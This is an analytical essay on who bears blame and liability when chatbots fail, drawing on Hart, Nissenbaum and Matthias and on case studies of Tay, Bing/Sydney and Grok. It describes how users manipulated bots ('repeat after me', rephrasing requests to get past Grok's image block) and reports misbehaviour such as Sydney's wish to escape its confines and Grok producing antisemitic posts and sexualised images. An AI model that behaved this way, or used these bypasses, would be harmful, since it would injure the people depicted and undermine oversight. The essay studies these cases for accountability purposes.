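# Who gets blamed when a chatbot fails: the developer, the deployer or the model

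## The parties to a chatbot failure and the meanings of "responsible"

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which a company has trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Businesses use chatbots to answer customers, and people use them for homework, companionship and advice. Since 2016, chatbots have insulted the public, given customers false information about refund rules and figured in lawsuits over deaths. Companies, journalists, judges and legislators have reached different conclusions about who should answer for such failures.

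When a chatbot fails, there are usually four candidates for responsibility. The *developer* is the company that trains the model. The *deployer* is the business or public body that offers the chatbot to its customers or the public. The *user* types the messages. The *model* is the trained system that produces the replies, and people often discuss it as though it had misbehaved. It is only one part of the product, which also has a name, a screen, written instructions and safety checks. *Blame* here means a moral judgement that someone did wrong, and *liability* means a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. A company can face either without the other, for example when it owes money although nobody thinks its staff did wrong.

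### How a reply reaches a user

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks the chatbot on a pet shop chain's website whether she can use her dog's flea drops on her cat. The chatbot replies that half a dose is safe. But the drops contain permethrin, which is poisonous to cats, and the cat dies.

That reply began with the developer, who collected web pages, books and forum posts and used them to adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicted the next fragment of text well. Perhaps one of those posts recommended the same half dose. If so, its writer had no say in how it was used, and probably nobody at the developer read it. The developer then trained the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. If the raters preferred confident answers to hedged ones, confident answers became more likely.

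Even inside one company, this work passes through many people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual handovers: some staff define the task and choose the data, others pick a type of model and a training procedure, others compare the trained versions and keep the one that scores best on a chosen measure, and a different group monitors the system in use. Often another company then adapts a finished general-purpose model to its own trade. If the company that made the model never specified what it was fit for, that company may be partly to blame for a bad fit.

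The pet-shop chain, as deployer, wrote the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In it, the chain told the model to use a friendly tone and to keep customers on the site instead of sending them elsewhere with questions. The chain also connected the chatbot to its product sheets, so that the model's input included the relevant sheet. The sheet for the flea drops left out the warning about cats. A deployer controls these things within limits, since the developer may add its own instructions or forbid certain uses by contract.

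Filters are separate programs that check the user's message, the draft reply or both, and block what they classify as dangerous. Either the developer or the deployer may run them. Here the developer supplied the filter and had agreed to keep it working for medical and veterinary questions, but it let the reply through.

The user controls what she types, what she leaves out and what she does afterwards, but she normally doesn't see the system prompt or the filter settings. The model generates a reply fragment by fragment, usually with some randomness in each one, so the same question an hour later might have got a correct answer. Nobody in the chain chose the sentence about half a dose, but several people made choices that made such a sentence more likely.

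In some incidents, one company is both the developer and the deployer. Microsoft built and ran Tay, the chatbot it put on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft also deployed the Bing chatbot in 2023, but OpenAI had built the underlying model. Air Canada, which lost a case over a refund in 2024, ran a customer-service bot whose maker nobody named. A company that does both jobs has no supplier to blame, but when two companies are involved, each can blame the other, and an outsider may not know that there are two.

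### Four senses of the word

The question of who was responsible for the death of the cat has several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. In the 1960s the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted them into role, cause, liability and capacity. Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* goes through his example of a drunken sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role). He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (cause). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity). The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the lives and property lost (liability). Hart adds that the captain is morally responsible too, and treats legal and moral responsibility as two kinds of liability.

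In the pet-shop case each sense of the word picks out somebody, or something, different:

- *Cause.* The model was responsible for the false sentence, in the way that a storm can be responsible for a wreck.
- *Role.* The developer was responsible for the veterinary filter, because it had taken on that duty.
- *Liability.* Suppose a court orders the pet-shop chain to pay, since the chain offered the advice to its own customer. The chain is then legally responsible for the loss.
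- *Capacity.* The chain's lawyer says that the customer should have asked a vet. That argument presupposes that she was responsible for her actions, as a sane adult is and a child of six is not.

Capacity determines who can be a candidate for blame. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two conditions at the core of Hart's thinking. A person must be able to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct her own behaviour. The customer meets both conditions, though that does not show that she did anything wrong. The staff of the two companies also meet them. Whether any model could meet them is a question for philosophers of mind, and the court in this example does not need to settle it.

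Hart's captain always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. As a statement of cause this may well have been true, or partly true, since anything that contributes to an outcome, including weather and machinery, can be a cause of it. But it did not address what the court had to decide, which was whether he had to pay and whether he deserved punishment. "The model did it" has the same weakness. It can be an accurate account of where the words came from, but it is false as a statement about liability, because a model has no assets to pay with and cannot be a defendant.

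Hart noticed that English uses tense to distinguish cause from liability, at least where the person is still alive. "She *was* responsible for the accident" gives a cause, while "she *is* responsible for it" assigns liability. People easily mix the two meanings in conversation. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines a host who finds a broken vase and asks who is responsible. The host wants to know whose fault it was and perhaps who will pay for it, rather than how it physically broke. A customer whose cat has died is in much the same position.

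One person's responsibility does not exclude another's, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* takes from the philosopher John Ladd. The pet-shop chain may owe the customer money, and the developer may also have failed in its duty over the filter. In public, people often argue about chatbots as if only one party could be responsible.

### Negligence and product liability

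Lawyers mostly analyze liability for a chatbot's replies in one of two ways. The first is *negligence*, which is failure to take the care the law requires towards someone. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her such care, did less than a reasonable person or company would have done, and so caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen. The customer might argue that a careful chain would have checked its product sheets and tested the chatbot with a few questions about cats.

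*Product liability* falls on those who make or sell a defective product, in some cases without proof that anyone was careless. The defect may be a fault in manufacture, a bad design or a missing warning. The customer would argue that the chatbot was defective instead of focusing on the conduct of the people behind it, but she might first have to persuade the court that a chatbot counts as a product.

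### Many hands, bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

Either route requires someone to work out who did what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making this harder, and that harm for which no one answers would become more common. She named four obstacles, and about 25 years later she, Cooper and other colleagues applied them to systems that learn from data.

Nissenbaum called the first obstacle *many hands*. When an organisation builds something from parts that other organisations supplied, the person nearest to an accident often did not make the decision that mattered. Machine learning makes this worse, since many people have already contributed to a ready-made model before anyone builds on it. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. That seems right for chatbots in particular, since a company can keep the transcript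 and a record of the system prompt and filter settings in use at the time.

*Bugs* are an obstacle because programmers speak of them as natural hazards of any large system that are nobody's fault. That excuse sounds more plausible now than it did in 1996, because statistical systems are expected to make some errors. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a cancer detector that is right 94 per cent of the time. Its makers can treat each missed tumour as an expected error, and if the detector does worse than promised, they can call the shortfall a bug. Both explanations leave out the people who decided to use a detector with that error rate.

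With *the computer as scapegoat*, people blame the computer for an injury and stop looking for other explanations. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays an active part in the death but has no intent. Her last obstacle, *ownership without liability*, is software companies' habit of claiming strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the terms that users click through. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies cite trade secrets when they refuse outside auditors.

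The blogger Andy Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that computers are easier to hold accountable than people. When strangers on an internet forum feed one another's delusions, most of them stay anonymous and nobody punishes them. When somebody loses touch with reality while using ChatGPT, the public immediately knows to condemn OpenAI, which can change the program. Masley has a good point, since a single large company is an easier target than a crowd, and one change to its product reaches every user. But his argument applies best when the developer and deployer are the same well-known firm, and is weaker when, for example, an airline's customers cannot find out who made its chatbot. Public condemnation also falls short of what Nissenbaum wanted, which was for the party at fault to come forward and answer for the harm. For harms to which many parties contributed,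 Cooper and colleagues recommend *strict liability*, meaning liability without proof of fault, so that whoever was best placed to prevent the harm pays for it instead of the victim.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought that somebody was usually to blame, even if that person was hard to identify. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that in some cases nobody is. He starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine controls it, and is responsible for the results, as long as it behaves as its manual describes. If it doesn't, the fault is in its construction and the maker is responsible.

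The usual way of assigning blame fails when a machine learns. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the maker could not have predicted the event because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Systems that learn by trial and error also have to make mistakes in order to learn. No human had enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

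One objection starts from Matthias's own concession, in a footnote, that the maker might still answer for selling lifts of this kind without proper warning of the dangers. For chatbots, that concession covers most cases. Nobody at the developer could have predicted the sentence about half a dose, but anybody there could have predicted that the model would sometimes give false advice in a confident tone. Matthias replies that a statistical forecast cannot rule out a particular error and so cannot settle who is responsible for it. This reply has some force when the complaint is about one sentence, but much less when it is about the decision to release the chatbot or connect it to a shop's product sheets, because a careful company bases such decisions on forecasts of that sort. His hardest cases are also machines that keep learning while they work, whereas a chatbot's model usually stays the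 same after release until the developer issues a new version.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four, concerning who is culpable, who can give a moral account of what happened, who answers to the public and who takes on the duty of preventing harm. A company might close one gap and leave the others open, for instance by paying compensation without explaining what happened. Matthias said in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. He was talking about power, and his remark only makes sense if there is somebody to hold to account.

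### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash and protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had left a known fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and charges against the safety driver were possible. Federal investigators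 later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off.

A chatbot usually has no operator at the controls, so the nearest person is the user. The closest equivalent to Elish's crumple zone is therefore the *misuse defence*, the argument that the user caused the harm by using the product improperly. Cooper and colleagues describe this as scapegoating the user and cite Tesla's handling of accidents with its Autopilot system. An essay on AIhub criticises Elish's idea as too narrow in another respect, because people also do the constant corrective work that prevents most failures, and the AI gets the credit for the result.

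Evidence on whom the public names does not fit Elish's pattern well. Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023), in *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, collected tweets about well-known incidents, including the Uber death and a biased hiring program at Amazon, and about comparable cases that involved no AI. Of 563 tweets that held someone or something responsible, 32 per cent named the algorithm, 13 per cent a company, 8 per cent the developer and only 6 per cent the user. This is a loose test, since few of the incidents involved chatbots and some of the attributions were neutral or even praise. Elish also never said that every failure produces a crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. Its technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiry had already traced it to the manufacturer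 by the time the story reached the press.

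## How companies explain their chatbots' failures

When a chatbot fails in public, the company that runs it is usually the first to explain why. It has the chat records, the system prompt and the list of recent changes, while outsiders mostly have screenshots. It also has a strong interest in who gets blamed. Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded to develop the Grok chatbot, have each offered several such explanations. Between them, they have blamed hostile users, long conversations, an unnamed employee and old code. How credible these explanations are depends partly on what the companies knew beforehand and what they changed afterwards.

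### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps. The company had designed it to sound like a teenage girl and to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The official site promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline early on Thursday, after about 16 hours, and deleted most of the offensive tweets, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, by the count in The Hustle's *Why, though?*

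Microsoft explained Tay's failure three times in two days. The first explanation had appeared by Thursday morning in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016). The company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In the same statement, which Snopes gives in full, Microsoft said that these responses indicated how some people were talking to the bot. Later that day, the company shifted its emphasis from Tay's learning to abuse by users. A spokesperson wrote of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and gave that as the reason for taking Tay down.

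On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published an apology titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

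Lee accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, but not for the tweets, which he said did not represent Microsoft or the way it had designed Tay. In Hart's terms, Microsoft had failed in its role of anticipating abuse, while the attackers had caused the harm. Still, Lee's use of the word "oversight" was a concession, because it implies that somebody should have noticed the problem, and a claimant in a negligence case has to show something very similar.

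Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, but reporters had already found at least part of it. If a user typed "repeat after me", Tay repeated whatever came next. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, called this a poorly conceived piece of programming. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about a security hole until it has closed it, and Lee said his team was still working on this one. But thousands of people already knew this trick, and naming it would have made it harder to say that users had exploited a vulnerability, since the function they used worked as intended.

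The trick doesn't explain all of Tay's worst remarks either. Some repeated users' words, but others seemed to be the bot's own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016) also noted. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The bot appears to have combined scraps of text it had picked up, and users didn't need to coordinate to get that answer. Lee didn't say how many people had joined the attack, how they had organised it or what share of the tweets came from it. Microsoft had deleted most of the tweets, so outsiders could not easily work this out.

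Lee said that Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users before its release and built in a lot of filtering. The company also had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using. Lee described Tay as a test of whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture, and Twitter as the logical place to reach a large number of users. TechRadar's writer thought that a company whose bot reused strangers' statements on Twitter should probably have guessed the outcome. Lee's answer, in effect, was that nobody can predict every misuse without making mistakes, often in public. That answer has some merit, but it does little to explain why the first public trial had to be open to everyone at once.

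Tay came back online by accident on 30 March. It repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest", then posted a joke about smoking cannabis in front of the police and a few foul-mouthed messages before Microsoft hid the account again. The Independent's *TayTweets* reported that Microsoft did not blame attackers this time, but said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. Although Microsoft had blamed attackers earlier, it made its correction in the bot. Its next bot, Zo, avoided politics so thoroughly that it would not discuss the Middle East even with a user who said he lived there, according to The Hustle.

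### Bing and "Sydney", February 2023

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later called Tay a catalysing event that forced the company to solve such problems before trying again. It tried again on a large scale in early February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's model customised for search, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

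The trouble started within days. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) describes a user who asked for showings of the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it was still 2022, and when the user objected, it called him "unreasonable and stubborn". *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports that the bot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after a Washington Post reporter disclosed his profession. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married.

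In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful replies or the wrong tone. It explained that very long chats "can confuse the model on what questions it is answering" and that the model sometimes reflects users' tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

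"Confuse" is a loose word for a fairly simple process. A language model keeps no separate memory of a chat. At each turn the product sends it the conversation so far, and the model produces a plausible continuation. If most of that text is a quarrel, more quarrelling is plausible. Microsoft's remark about tone describes this quite well and shows why limiting the length of chats could help.

That limit came on Friday 17 February, when Microsoft capped users at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one answer. In its announcement, Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. A deployer can make this kind of repair alone because it changes the product and not the model. It is also easy to undo. The caps rose to 6 turns per session and 60 per day the following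 Tuesday, and the daily cap was 100 by that Friday (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). Sessions soon went up to 8 turns (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*).

Microsoft did not clearly blame anyone. Its use of "provoked" could imply that users were at fault, but the same post thanks them for testing the limits of the service. The company referred to "the model" without naming OpenAI, either in that post or in the announcement of the caps. It also said that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision". That explanation may fit Roose's long conversation, which was unlike a web search, but it does not fit the case of the man who asked when a film was showing.

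### The complaint from India and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft presented the failures as unexpected. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, it attributed the caps to "a handful of cases" and said it would not typically find such long chats in internal testing. Scott told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. The user quoted it as saying "You are irrelevant and doomed" and warning that no one would listen to or believe them. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) saw in the thread all the misbehaviour that came to light in February 2023, and quotes a reply in which the bot calls itself "perfect and superior" and beyond feedback. Microsoft has since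 taken the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

This thread supports only limited conclusions. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, although they closely resemble the later ones. Microsoft told the press that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", and that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. The system behind the complaint may therefore have differed from the one released in February. There is also no sign that the complaint reached the people building Bing. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who publicised the thread, thought the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. When Mollman asked about the exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and referred him to a blog post.

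The thread does show that Microsoft had a report of this behaviour about eleven weeks before the launch. Scott may have been right that nobody could discover it in a laboratory, but somebody had already discovered it in a public test that Microsoft says informed its work on the new Bing. An organisation can hold information that its decision-makers never see, which is one form of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. This makes the surprise more believable, but it doesn't excuse Microsoft, whose test users had nowhere better than a general support forum to report such behaviour.

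OpenAI's part is harder to establish. Later in 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the technology into Bing without training it more. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dates the warning to early that year. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* recounts that one of OpenAI's main worries was that the chatbot would give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that the company had held Sydney back at first while it built what he called a "safety harness".

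Nadella's remark is compatible with the warning, since Microsoft may have done a good deal of safety work and still released the product before OpenAI thought it was ready. If the Journal's sources were right, most of the blame for the timing belongs to Microsoft, the deployer. OpenAI also bears some blame because it supplied a model it had doubts about, though it is unclear what it could have done to stop the launch. In February, Microsoft said in its posts that long chats had confused the model, and readers had no way of knowing that OpenAI might have predicted this.

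### Grok in 2025: an employee, then a code path

Grok publicly answers questions on X (formerly Twitter) when users tag its account. By the spring of 2025, xAI owned X, so Grok's developer and deployer belonged to the same group. Twice that year, xAI blamed an employee for a Grok failure.

In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval. Then, on 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as how often HBO had changed its name and a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the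 replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

When xAI posted an explanation, it said that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 in the morning. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated company policy and bypassed the existing review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the post and notes that xAI did not name anyone or show what had changed or how it got past review. The phrase "rogue employee", which many people remember from this episode, came from one of Grok's replies, not from xAI's statement.

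xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These fit the explanation well, since if one person got round the review, the review needed tightening. But DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, observed that this was already the second lone-employee story, and she wanted audit trails for outputs. A company can plausibly blame one person the first time. When it has to do so again three months later, the more important question is why one person could still do this, and that is a question for management. xAI also attributed a later reply, in which Grok doubted the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into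 conversations*.

Grok had a worse failure in July. Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had improved it significantly, but by July 8 it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as someone celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and tagged an X account that appears to have had nothing to do with her, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

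Over the next four days xAI and its owner gave three explanations that do not sit easily together:

- Early on 9 July the Grok account said that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech. It added that users' reports helped it "update the model where training could be improved", in a statement that Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes. This suggested a fault in the training.
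- The same day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This put the blame partly on the model and partly on the people manipulating it.
- Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and said that the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot. This, it said, was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

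The Friday account is the most detailed that either company has given of any of these failures. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update restored "deprecated", or retired, instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find which instructions had caused the problem, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the system and comparing the results, and settled on three passages. The first told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and language of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these passages led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

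This mechanism is plausible and resembles Microsoft's earlier explanation that Bing reflected its users' tone. Outsiders could also partly check it by giving a model the same instructions and a hateful thread. But xAI called these lines "the main culprits" and did not explain why its staff had told Grok not to mind offending people, later retired that instruction, and then released an update that restored it.

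xAI's claim that the underlying model had nothing to do with Grok's behaviour is also doubtful. How a model responds to being told not to fear giving offence depends on its training, and another model might have become rude without praising Hitler. The experiments xAI described were meant to find which wording in the instructions caused the behaviour, so they cannot rule out the model as a contributing cause. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame something other than the model, since it was about to put the same technology in Tesla cars. KnowTechie reports that the historian Angus Johnston disputed the claim that Grok had been manipulated, citing cases where it had started the hateful talk unprovoked. Those cases count more against Musk's explanation than the engineers', although the engineers' explanation relies on earlier posts in a thread and so does not easily account for them either.

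In May, xAI said that people would review every change to the prompt and monitor the answers day and night, but in July, less than two months later, unintended instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI also promised again in July to publish the prompt, which is useful only if the published text matches what the model receives.

### Grok in 2026: the users

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users, and people began asking it to undress real women, and in some cases children, in photographs. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably showed minors.

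X's first official response, on 3 January, warned users but included no apology or changes to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). X's safety team wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The warning echoed Musk's reply to a user who had compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what it writes. New terms of service that took effect on 15 January stated that users are responsible for the AI content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) said X was blaming the platform's users instead of the company.

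The misuse defence has more substance here than it had for Tay or Bing. People who asked for such pictures, unlike the man looking for cinema times, knew what they were doing, and some were committing a serious crime. But one party's guilt does not cancel another's, and the pen is a poor comparison because xAI, unlike a pen's maker, could decide which pictures to block. It used that control eleven days after the warning, and in doing so admitted having it, whatever the earlier statement had implied. On 14 January X announced, in a statement quoted by DW, that it had blocked all users from editing real people into revealing clothes, and had blocked the generation of such images wherever they were illegal.

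It did not work well at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that several outlets had found Grok would still undress people. TechSpot reported that testers in Britain could do it with free accounts, often just by rephrasing the request. In July xAI took its argument that users were to blame to court. *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode, 2026) describes how the company sued one of its own users, who was already under arrest, and asked that he cover its costs from the lawsuits his alleged victims had brought. The company told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material that year. Those numbers are substantial, but they measure X's actions against users, not how readily Grok produced the images. Masnick also recalls that Musk himself had joined the bikini trend early on, asking Grok for one such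 picture with his own face and calling the result "perfect".

Virginia and Oregon have since argued the opposite, suing Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards that most of its competitors use. It cites the system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean underage. One benefit of the promise to publish prompts is that critics can quote them. Virginia also says that X misled the public about the January fix, because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

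New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that names Musk personally and alleges that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet. If the states can prove them, the images were a foreseeable result of how xAI had set up Grok, and the company had made its plans with users' bad intentions in mind. Blaming "bad actors" would then leave out xAI's own part in what happened.

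Grok also had smaller failures in 2026. In March, X said it was urgently investigating racist posts by Grok, according to an OECD entry from that month. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August users got Grok to post offensive and violent messages about Musk, apparently by asking it to repeat text from their own profiles. People had done almost the same thing to Tay ten years earlier. Also in August, xAI blamed a temporary bug for gibberish replies, according to another OECD entry, and in this case there is little reason to doubt the explanation.

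### Explanations and remedies compared

A company's repairs are often better evidence of what went wrong than its statements. Microsoft blamed attackers for Tay and withdrew the bot, and X blamed users for the images and then restricted Grok. If users had been the whole problem, bans and prosecutions would have been enough. Both companies instead changed something they had always controlled, which suggests that their engineers did not share the view in the first press statements.

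The explanations also differ in how much of them outsiders can check. xAI's July 2025 account gives times, wording and a method. Its account of the May incident gives little more than a time, so the public has to trust its claim that an employee acted without authorisation. Lee's claim of a "coordinated attack" is partly checkable, because reporters could confirm that users got the chatbot to repeat their words, but not that they coordinated. None of these accounts goes beyond the technical cause to explain how the company decided the product was ready, who objected or what testing it skipped. OpenAI gave some of this information in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

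| Incident | Whom or what the company named | What it changed | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | The bot's learning, then users in a "coordinated attack"; Lee also admitted an oversight | Took Tay offline; its successor Zo avoided politics | Briefly: Tay posted foul-mouthed tweets after an accidental restart on 30 March |
| Bing, February 2023 | Long chats that "confuse" the model, and users' tone | Capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day, then loosened the caps within days | It was probably a recurrence already: a user in India had reported similar replies in November 2022 |
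| Grok, February 2025 | An employee | Withdrew the instruction | Yes: another unapproved prompt change in May |
| Grok, May 2025 | An "unauthorized modification" by someone unnamed | Published prompts; promised stricter review and a 24-hour monitoring team | In another form: unintended instructions went live in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | The model's compliance with users (Musk), then a code path and old instructions (xAI) | Removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt | Yes: racist posts in March 2026 and other offensive posts in August |
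| Grok, January 2026 | Users who prompted it, later "bad actors" | Limited image tools to paying users, then blocked some edits and restricted images by country | Yes: testers got round the block within days, and Virginia alleges that the separate app and website still allowed such images |

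## How the press and the public assign blame

Most people learn of a company's explanation for a failure through news stories and social media, where journalists and readers can adopt, dispute or ignore it. Two groups of researchers examined reactions to Tay in newspapers and on Twitter. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether people who blame a machine go easier on the company behind it.

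### Newspapers and Twitter users on Tay

*Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories from 13 online newspapers in Spanish and English, including El País, The Guardian and Wired. Three coders recorded whom each story held responsible, what it gave as the cause and whom it presented as harmed. Forty per cent of the stories blamed Twitter users and 17 per cent blamed Microsoft. A third described an orchestrated attack, which was Peter Lee's explanation, while 14 per cent gave Tay's machine-learning code as the cause.

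A third of the stories described Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed. Only 12 per cent counted women or the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted among the victims. Portraying the chatbot as the victim makes its users the obvious culprits and makes the company look more like its protector than its manufacturer.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's view, and they add that 21 per cent of the stories repeated lines from Satya Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. They are probably right about the emphasis, but reporters who pass on a company's claim do not necessarily endorse it, and a story can blame users and still criticise the company. The sample is also limited, because the researchers chose the newspapers partly by readership in Spain and date the stories from April to November 2016, which would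 leave out the first week, including the day Tay failed.

Franklin and colleagues found nearly the opposite in tweets about other AI incidents, where people named the algorithm far more often than the user. The most likely reason for the difference is that some of Tay's users were trying to make it misbehave, whereas nobody wanted the self-driving Uber to hit a pedestrian.

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied what sort of thing people took Tay to be. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that commented on Tay's actions or personality in the two weeks after its launch. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared notes to catch each other's blind spots.

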